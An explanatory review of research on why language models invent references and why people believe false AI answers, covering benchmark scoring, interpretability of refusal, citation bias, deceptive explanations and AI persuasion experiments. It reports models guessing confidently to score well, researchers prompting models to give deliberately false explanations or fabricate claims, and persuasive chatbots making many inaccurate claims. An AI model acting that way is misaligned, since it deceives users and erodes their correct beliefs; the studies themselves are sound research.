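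The obscurity of most articles is a poor explanation for why models invent references, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Authors want readers, so the same article tends to appear on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Few references should therefore be one-off facts, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. An earlier version of the work had seemed to support the obscurity explanation. In it, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web access for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and two of them moved the degree to Harvard or MIT.

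They suggest that the fault may lie in how a model stores its training text. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. They do not test this explanation, but it fits the invented references that mix real authors, real journals and a plausible title. A model that had not been trained on the literature could hardly combine its parts so well.

### Tests that reward a guess

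Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of models discourage this, since most award a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a reference right. Under the usual scoring, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns 0, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t sure, and charging t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t = 0.75 an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the same guess now has an average score of

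0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

(The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) At exactly 75% confidence the gain and the loss cancel, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. A higher threshold makes even fairly confident answers unprofitable:

| Confidence required | Cost of an error | Average score of a guess with a 10% chance | Average score of a guess with an 80% chance |
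|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. The proposal adds that the penalty should appear in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and that the change should apply to the well-known benchmarks, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

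The 2026 paper shows how ordinary scoring can penalize a safer system. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They then added a safeguard that had each model answer every question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This cut wrong answers from between 28% and 47% of the questions to between 9% and 20%. But the safeguard also discarded some correct answers, lowering accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

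This makes the incentive clear, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from it. Companies also test their models in other ways, and they choose which benchmarks to optimize for. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Some separate evidence suggests that the later stages of training contribute too. OpenAI's own charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. So the finished chatbot may sound sure even where the original model's probabilities would have indicated doubt.

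### A familiar name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model declines to answer or guesses. They studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, and built a more readable copy of parts of its network. The copy's units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or high blood pressure. The researchers traced how the features strengthened or suppressed one another for a given question, then turned some of them up or down in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

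In one test, researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude did not recognise the name and, as a chatbot, replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote that he plays pickleball. The first stage of training produces a model that guesses, and later training had added something that suppressed the guessing.

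In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthened it. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

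This arrangement fails when the model has plenty of information about a person but not the fact in question. The researchers asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude answered that it could not confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, and these suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, Claude declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

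So a model can be more likely to invent an answer about a prominent researcher than about an obscure one, because recognising the name leads it to answer even when it lacks the information. Prominent names also make a reference look more credible to readers. The publications that ChatGPT attributed to well-known physicists in Teresa Kubacka's test would fit this explanation, although they came from another company's model and from a time when chatbots were less likely to decline a question.

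The evidence has clear limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are successes. They had to alter the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. In the Karpathy answer, the model attached a real paper to the wrong author, so the example shows why the model did not decline but cannot show how a model composes the title of a paper that doesn't exist.

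### How an invented citation affects the model

Citations can also come from users, who may paste in a claim with a source attached. If the source is invented, it might mislead the model as well as the user.

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, collected about 82,000 false claims and attached made-up attributions to them. For example, they put "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that" before the claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. They tested three models that were already old. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 24% without a citation to 61% with a source that suited the topic and 64% with one picked at random. The error rates of Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B rose by 8 to 19 points.

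These rates are rough. Another model, GPT-4.1, decided which answers counted as errors, and it was right only 75% of the time when tested on a separate benchmark. It couldn't look up sources, and it sometimes marked an answer wrong for containing an implausible citation. Part of the increase may therefore come from answers that merely repeated such a citation.

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, added the cases that Mao and colleagues had left out. They combined true and false claims with real and invented citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and compared the error rates of seven models with and without a citation. Accepting a false claim counts as an error, and so does denying a true one. Invented citations made every model worse on true claims, but on false claims the results went both ways:

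| Model | Rise in errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 points | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 19.6 points | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 points | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 points | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 points | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 points | No clear change |

The decreases on false claims ranged from 6.5 points for Claude to 13.9 for Llama, and the increases went up to 4.6.

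Khurana and colleagues interpret the rise on true claims as poor reasoning under the pressure of authority, but an invented citation may have made the three models at the top of the table less likely to accept the claim it accompanied. Those models lost the most on true claims and were the only ones that improved on false claims. Deference to authority should have had the opposite effect on both. It fits the results for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 only on false claims, which the citation made them more likely to accept.

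An invented article in a minor journal had about as much effect as one in *Nature*. The wording of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the riskiest formats for most models, whereas a bare name and year usually did the least harm. Invented references had the least effect on claims about law.

Some of the rise on true claims may be an artefact. The benchmark often attributed a claim to a source from an unrelated field, and an answer that rejects such an attribution is correct even if the claim is true. The judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, could not look up sources and might have counted some of these answers as errors. Two people who labelled a sample of 1,500 answers agreed with each other 91% of the time, but that doesn't show how often the judge was right.

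The two studies show that a citation can change a model's answer without adding any evidence, and that the direction of the change depends on the model. A user who asks a second chatbot about a doubtful reference may therefore get an answer that the reference has distorted. Neither study tests Schwartz's situation, in which the user asked a model about a citation it had written.

### What newer training and retrieval have changed

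Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Part of the improvement comes from models declining to answer more often. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Its successor, GPT-5-mini, made far fewer errors because it often declined. The older model still scored slightly higher on plain accuracy, but GPT-5-mini overtook it when the instructions explained the scoring.

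Models still guess, though less than they used to. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All were wrong, and none had searched the web. The four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer more often when the instructions set a larger penalty for errors. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have done.

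Newer models answer more questions correctly, but they don't always decline more often when they lack the answer. Live in the Future, a little-known website, reports that GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, answering 57% of the questions correctly. The site also reports that when the model lacked the right answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times in ten. If that rate applies to every question it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of the whole test.

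Retrieval is most effective against the cause of invented references that Kalai and colleagues suspect, because a model that finds an article's record no longer has to reconstruct the title from memory. It helps less if the model writes its answer first and looks for sources afterwards. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Dassen and colleagues that up to 57% of the citations in retrieval systems are added this way. The cited article may be real, but the model did not use it to produce the claim.

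## What makes a false answer believable: experiments on citations, explanations and tone, 2024 to 2026

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a system that attached links to finished answers and tested whether the links made people trust the answers more. Other researchers have varied an answer's explanation, the amount of detail, or how confident it sounds. In these experiments, people judged each answer without further argument from the chatbot.

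### Links that few people looked at

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024, and each asked the system ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the system cut to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no links, one link or five. The system found the links by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw links, it substituted links from other participants' questions, so the pages had nothing to do with the answer. Each link appeared only as a number, and moving the mouse over it showed the page's address.

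Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10:

| Links shown | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One link raised trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. The standardised effects are 0.16 and 0.19, so even the larger one is slightly below what researchers usually call small. Participants already trusted the answers without links a good deal, which left limited room for a rise.

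The overall effect is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as if they came from 3,040 people. Someone who gives one answer a 9 will probably rate the next one highly too, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten from different people. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the margin of error would nearly double. The increase from five links would still be statistically significant by the usual test, but the increase from one link would narrowly fail it.

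Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that links raised trust even when they were random. Their regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature separately, gives a gain of 0.394 points for having any link and a loss of 0.268 if the link is random. A random link would therefore be better than none by

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

They report no significance test for this difference. With roughly 870 ratings of answers that had random links, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.11, so 0.126 is weak evidence. They also looked at only the answers whose random links participants had viewed. These averaged 7.55, not significantly lower than the 7.73 for answers without links. But people who look at a link may have already doubted the answer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the link.

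The design gives a better reason to think that irrelevant links work. A random link looked the same as a valid one until the participant moved the mouse over the number, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (9.77%). For the rest, a random link should have had the same effect as a valid one. This makes the estimated loss of 0.268 points hard to explain. To pull the average down that far, the answers whose links were revealed would have to score about 2.7 points lower than the rest, but they averaged 7.55, well above that level. People who had seen an irrelevant address also did not trust later answers significantly less, so the loss probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups.

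The study provides little evidence about overreliance because nobody assessed whether the answers were correct. Trusting an answer more because it has a link is harmful only when the answer is wrong, and wrong answers can have the same numbered links as correct ones.

### Why people don't check

The 9.77% figure is generous because it counts any mouse movement over a link, not just visits to the page. Of the people who saw links, 42% looked at one or more addresses during the session. The share was 25% in the group with one link per answer and 58% in the group with five. Some of that difference may come from accidental mouse movements, since five links are easier to touch than one.

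Ding and colleagues explain the lack of checking by drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier, who connected trust with a willingness not to monitor someone. A driver who trusts a mechanic does not stand beside the car during the repair. Peter LoDuca trusted his colleague in the same way in Mata v. Avianca. On this account, people find an answer more trustworthy when they can check it, and then don't check it because they trust it.

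The data partly fit this account. Participants who rated an answer lower were more likely to have looked at its links. But they looked before they finished rating, so either doubt led them to look or an unconvincing address made them doubtful. Ding and colleagues also suggest that links serve as social proof, a sign that somebody else endorses the claim. If people counted endorsements, they should have rated answers with five links higher than answers with one. The results fit better with the idea that people notice only whether an answer has a source, though one link may already provide most of the endorsement they want.

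Effort offers another explanation. A check is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it reveals an error, L is the harm from believing the error, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that reading an answer takes 15 seconds, opening its source and finding the relevant passage takes two minutes, and one answer in 20 is wrong. Someone who checks every answer spends 40 minutes on each error they find. That is a poor use of time for an idle question about the distance to the moon, and a very good one for a lawyer about to file a brief.

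Participants could see the addresses by moving a mouse, so effort can't fully explain why they ignored them. But people can learn little about an answer from an address alone, and the participants received two dollars whether the answers were true or not, so they may not have cared. To separate trust from indifference, an experiment would have to give people something to lose by believing a false answer.

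### False explanations of the news

Reasons, like sources, can support a claim, and they persuade without the reader having to look anything up. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberately false explanations. The researchers generated them with GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, by prompting it to continue sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." after a true headline.

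The 1,192 American participants each judged 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation. About half the verdicts were wrong, and participants learned only at the end that some had been deceptive.

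One true headline reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland. The false explanation, a typical example, stated that he had never done so and had only visited troops in Germany who might later go to Poland. It supplies a specific alternative account with little argument, and the reader would need to know the news to see that it is wrong.

A wrong label alone left belief in false headlines 0.71 points higher than an honest label did, and a false explanation added another 0.32 points. More than two thirds of the combined effect came from the label. The explanation's effect is the most reliable result in the study, because the researchers randomly decided who saw explanations and both groups received wrong labels.

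The effect on true headlines is harder to interpret. Danry and colleagues report regression coefficients of −1.72 for a wrong label and −0.72 for the explanation, and describe them as falls in belief. Together they would total 2.44 points on a scale that spans only four. But the paper also finds that false explanations made ratings about 14 percentage points less accurate than before any feedback, which is only about half a point. The two results are consistent if the coefficients are interaction terms, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. The description of the statistical model suggests that they are. The effects on true headlines would then be 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 for the label and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40 for the explanation.

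| Statement | Wrong label | Added by a false explanation | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | +0.71 | +0.32 | +1.03 |
| True headline, coefficients read as total effects | −1.72 | −0.72 | −2.44 |
| True headline, coefficients read as interactions | −1.01 | −0.40 | −1.41 |

Under either interpretation, false explanations weakened belief in true headlines at least as much as they strengthened belief in false ones. A study that tested only false headlines would have missed the effect on true ones.

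Explanations had no detectable effect on belief in trivia beyond that of the label. The label itself moved belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, compared with 0.71 for false headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that people accept trivia more readily because little depends on it. It may also be that when people have no idea whether a statement is true, the label produces most of the change in their belief, so an explanation adds little.

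The trivia results deserve extra caution for another reason. The paper gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement, with an honest explanation about matte black paint and a deceptive one about bright orange paint. Flight recorders are in fact orange. Anyone who accepted the "deceptive" explanation of that item had learned something true. (The honest explanation also came from GPT-3, so this may be an ordinary hallucination that got past the researchers.)

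### Whether false explanations persuade better than honest ones

Danry and colleagues also measured how far each person's rating moved, in either direction, after the AI's verdict. False explanations moved ratings further than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The paper's title refers to this finding, though the researchers had not planned the comparison before collecting the data. They suggest that false explanations benefit from novelty and emotional content, which also help false news spread. But they found no significant difference in sentiment between the honest and false explanations, which counts against the suggestion about emotion.

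A simpler possible explanation is that false verdicts had more room to change people's ratings. People often have some idea whether a headline is true, so an honest verdict tends to agree with them and a false one tends to contradict them. If someone rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, an honest verdict can raise that rating by only one point, but a false verdict can lower it by three.

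The same thing happens in a calculation with probabilities. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a claim is true, and believes that the AI gives the right verdict nine times in ten. The odds in favour of the claim are 80 to 20, or 4. They become

4 × 9 = 36 if the AI says the claim is true, a probability of about 97%

4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 if the AI says it is false, a probability of about 31%

This person's belief rises by 17 points when the AI agrees with them and falls by 49 when it contradicts them, although they trust the AI equally in both cases. A false verdict can therefore change beliefs more than an honest one, even if it is no better argued.

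An experiment with a different design supports this interpretation. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had people rate claims from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response. Participants moved 25 points less towards the AI's position when they thought it agreed with them than when they thought it disagreed. The AI was always right on the factual questions, so dishonesty can't explain the difference.

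Danry and colleagues' result is still worrying in practice, because a user with a correct belief has more to lose from a false answer than to gain from a true one. But it is weak evidence that falsehood itself makes an explanation convincing. To test that, researchers would need to compare honest and false explanations among people who start equally opposed to the verdict.

### Whether the reasons support the verdict

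Danry and colleagues also asked whether people notice when an explanation, even if accurate, would not support the AI's verdict. They called an explanation logically valid if the verdict had to be right whenever the explanation was true. One false headline reported that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. The explanation that he had offered to buy Facebook counted as valid. Another false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation described a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. It was invalid because the headline could have been false even if the tour was real.

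Participants believed false headlines less when the false explanation was invalid, with a coefficient of −0.35. (One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the coefficient's sign, the conclusion and the abstract indicate a decrease.) The researchers found no significant effect of validity for true headlines.

They conclude that training in logic could protect people. The evidence for this is thin. Each headline had only one false explanation, so valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines, which differed in much more than the logic. One headline with an invalid explanation claimed that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce after her husband announced that he was gay. People may have rejected it because it was outlandish, whatever the explanation. A better test would show the same headline to all readers, with a valid explanation for some and an invalid one for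 others.

In a further analysis, the researchers had GPT-4 estimate how believable each statement in an explanation would seem to people, and how well it would seem to support the verdict. Explanations whose statements seemed to support the verdict better changed beliefs more, for both true and false headlines. How believable the statements seemed had no significant effect. If this holds up, how well evidence seems to support a claim matters more than how believable the evidence itself seems. But the finding relies on a model's guesses about what people would think, and the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the data.

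A logically valid explanation can still mislead a reader if its facts are invented. "The journal reports a 9% rise, so there was a rise" is valid even if the journal reported no such rise. Training in logic might help people reject an irrelevant source, but it would not have helped Phil Davis catch ChatGPT's invented study.

### More detail, and a moderate tone

Chatbots tend to add facts and figures to their answers and usually state them without hedging. Wu and colleagues varied both features. Their 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, using a slider that they could not leave at 50, so they had to lean one way. They earned a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims.

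A response with little detail contained one source, one key fact and at most one statistic. A detailed response contained at least two of each. The researchers also wrote each response in three tones. The hedged version had phrases such as "I'm not sure", the highly confident version had phrases such as "undoubtedly", and the medium version had neither.

| Tone | Average shift towards the AI's position | How much people thought the AI had influenced them (0 to 100) |
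|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 56.7 |
| Medium | 15.6 points | 63.1 |
| Highly confident | 13.2 points | 61.9 |

In the statistical model, extra detail shifted beliefs by a further 3.7 points and multiplied the odds that people would reverse their position by about 2.4. Someone with a 20% chance of changing sides after a brief answer would therefore have about a 37% chance after a detailed one. A medium tone multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 2.1 compared with a hedged tone. A highly confident tone shifted beliefs further than a hedged one but did not produce significantly more reversals.

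Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence puts people off. That may be right, but their statistical model compares the medium and highly confident tones only with the hedged one, not directly with each other. The wording could also be responsible. The researchers had a language model create the hedged and highly confident versions by adding phrases to the medium one, and "I can confidently say" sounds odd before a simple fact like "the 2016 Olympics took place in Rio de Janeiro".

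The medium tone, which was the most persuasive, was also the one the model used when the researchers gave it no instructions about confidence. If a chatbot also uses this tone when it guesses, its guesses get the same advantage as its correct answers, and readers cannot use the tone to tell them apart.

The study does not show which kind of detail persuades, because sources, facts and statistics increased together. Ding and colleagues found that five links did no better than one, which suggests that the extra facts and figures mattered more than the extra sources. Everyone in Wu and colleagues' study saw at least one source, so it cannot show the effect of an answer with none. More text is not always more persuasive. In Danry and colleagues' data, longer false explanations were less effective against true headlines, and each additional word went with 0.03 points more belief in the headline.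 For false headlines, length made no detectable difference.

The AI's factual answers in this experiment were all correct, so these differences are not evidence that detail makes people believe falsehoods. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The results apply to false answers only if readers cannot tell that the details are false, which is likely for an obscure subject and less likely for a familiar one. One of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, accepted a wrong answer because of its invented statistics.

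The sample may also overstate how easily people change their minds. About 94% of participants reported at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers also excluded ten of the 320 recruits for getting fewer than half of the factual claims right. Since the AI was always correct, some of them had presumably rejected its answers, but excluding so few people can't have changed the averages by much.

### Whether good writing passes for competence

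Fluent writing does not seem to be the main reason people believe false answers, though a common explanation is that they mistake it for knowledge. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the bare words "This is TRUE" had a larger effect than the explanation that followed them in other groups. If fluency were the main cause, a verdict with no prose should have had little effect. Several of GPT-3's explanations were clumsy, and at least one broke off in mid-sentence, but the explanations still changed beliefs about headlines.

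Those participants had a reason to defer to the label, because the researchers presented the AI as a source of feedback on whether statements were true. People who reported more trust in AI followed wrong labels more closely, but among people who saw explanations, trust made no significant additional difference. So whether people believe a wrong answer seems to depend partly on what they already think of its source. Users who took ChatGPT for a search engine made a similar assumption about where its words came from.

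Fluency may still help create that reputation over months of use, or make users less alert to individual errors. Neither experiment tests this. A test would show people the same false claim in polished and clumsy prose, with nothing else changed. Danry and colleagues did examine how easy their explanations were to read. Easier text was associated with slightly lower belief in true headlines, a result at the edge of statistical significance, and had no detectable effect on belief in false ones.

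The evidence is mixed on whether a friendly manner, as distinct from fluency, makes a chatbot's errors more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a Penn State experiment in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong. But *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) found that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its errors on a difficult quiz. A chatbot can be polite without being chatty, so the two results need not conflict, but they make it unsafe to assume that every pleasant feature of a chatbot makes its errors more believable.

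### How people come to doubt something true

People can reason soundly and still lose a correct belief. In the earlier calculation, one contradiction from the AI lowered the person's confidence from 80% to 31% because the person wrongly assumed that the AI was right nine times in ten. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right about half the time, so its verdicts should not have changed anyone's beliefs. The participants did not know this, and they received no feedback that could have taught them.

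Certainty offers some protection. If the same person had started at 99%, the contradiction would have lowered their confidence to about 92%. Wu and colleagues also found smaller shifts and fewer reversals among people who started with stronger views. But certainty also protects false beliefs, and people hold much of what they know with only moderate confidence; most who remember a news story could not say where they read it.

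Danry and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about the topic of each statement. Those who claimed more knowledge were not significantly better at resisting wrong labels. When a false explanation supported a false headline, they believed the headline slightly more than others did. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. A test of their actual knowledge would have been more informative than their own estimates.

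A tendency to reflect did not help either. Participants answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a standard test of whether someone stops to think. Earlier research had found that people who do well on such puzzles are better at recognising false news, but in this study participants' scores made no significant difference to how they responded to the AI's wrong verdicts. Three puzzles are a crude measure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But a reader who does not know whether Biden met troops in Poland cannot work it out by thinking harder.

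A chatbot can also weaken a true belief by sounding unsure of it. In Wu and colleagues' study, 19.3% of all responses moved away from the position the AI supported. The share was 22.7% when the AI hedged and between 17% and 18% for each of the other tones. (The paper's text gives 45.1% for the highly confident tone, but its own counts work out at 17.5%.) On the factual claims, the AI supported the true position, so these responses moved away from the truth. Many of these cases came from participants misreading which side the AI was on, which happened in 9.8% of all trials. Participants who were less certain at the start were more likely to make this mistake.

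Whether hedging helps readers therefore depends on how well calibrated it is. A chatbot that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong leads readers to give up some false beliefs and few correct ones. If it hedges at random, or attaches the same cautious phrase to everything, readers lose more correct beliefs too. Wu and colleagues could not measure the value of "I'm not sure" because they added the phrase only to correct answers.

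Several of the false explanations in Danry and colleagues' study cast doubt on the source of a true story. One traced a story about rats invading a New York Chipotle to a British tabloid and unnamed managers, and added that no reliable outlet had reported it. Another dismissed a poll on Biden's popularity because of who had supposedly paid for it. A third attributed a report on asylum policy to a four-year-old draft. The researchers did not analyse these explanations as a group, so it is unclear whether they worked better than the rest.

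The second and third were logically invalid, since a poll can be right whoever pays for it and an old draft can describe a real policy. But the researchers could not detect any effect of validity for true headlines. Invented details about a source may be enough to make someone doubt a true report, even if those details would prove nothing about the report. A reader can therefore come to distrust a real source, as Teresa Kubacka feared, without seeing a fake reference.

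## Experiments on persuasion in live conversation, 2025 to 2026

Someone who doubts a single written answer can look it up or ignore it. In a conversation, they can also object or ask for more, and the chatbot can respond with further claims, as ChatGPT did whenever Steven Schwartz asked for more cases. Several large experiments have measured how much these conversations change people's views, and whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for something true.

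### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model, and rated it again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, in fields such as housing, immigration and health care, and instructed the model to argue for a position they had chosen. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

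A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message GPT-4o had written, making the conversation 41% more persuasive. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

To find out what made the conversations persuasive, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing. The most effective instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and drawing out participants' views did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

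GPT-4o then picked out every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in total. A newer version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.76, but its plausible range is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were only eight instructions to compare.

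A model with web access rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy often fell where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the instruction to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Changes to the models themselves had mixed effects:

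| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Having Llama models send the reply that a second model expected to persuade most | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training Llama models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.89 points |
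| Telling the largest Llama model to fabricate information | No clear change | −2.51 points |

The last row suggests that the extra false claims are a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people change their minds. The test is weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so both groups read a similar mix of true and false statements. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions in the project, where those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

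Even as a by-product, the false claims add up. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model expected to be most persuasive, the chatbot made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% of them were inaccurate:

22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation

To find the false claims, a participant would have to check all 22, since the false ones look like the rest. Assuming two minutes per claim, that would take 44 minutes. An average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, of which about one was inaccurate. Checking them all would take 11 minutes, still longer than the conversation.

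### Champion debaters against chatbots

If the number of claims matters this much, a chatbot should beat even a very good human debater, because it can write much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which ten policy positions they could argue best, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and earned more if they persuaded more.

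Participants discussed one of these positions by text with a debater or an AI model. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, so the result does not depend on an announcement that the answers came from an AI. (Some people may have guessed, because the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.)

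The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a training tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

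Limiting the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed was far more effective. It eliminated the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (plausible range −1.7 to +1.6).

The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was probably more persuasive than humans because it gave more information. The average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasion between the 13 groups they compared, which included humans and AI. After controlling for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasion between humans and AI.

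The coached debaters' results fit this account badly. They made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made about 12. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a threefold increase, went with 4.2 more points of persuasion. If equal proportional increases had equal effects, going from 4.6 to 12 should have added about 3.6 points. Either the debaters persuaded more with each claim, or the limits hurt the AI in other ways. Participants felt less understood by the slowed AI and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the drops in how much they learned and how strong they found its arguments were nearly twice as large. Claim density predicts persuasion well, but nobody has yet varied it while holding length and speed constant.

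Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

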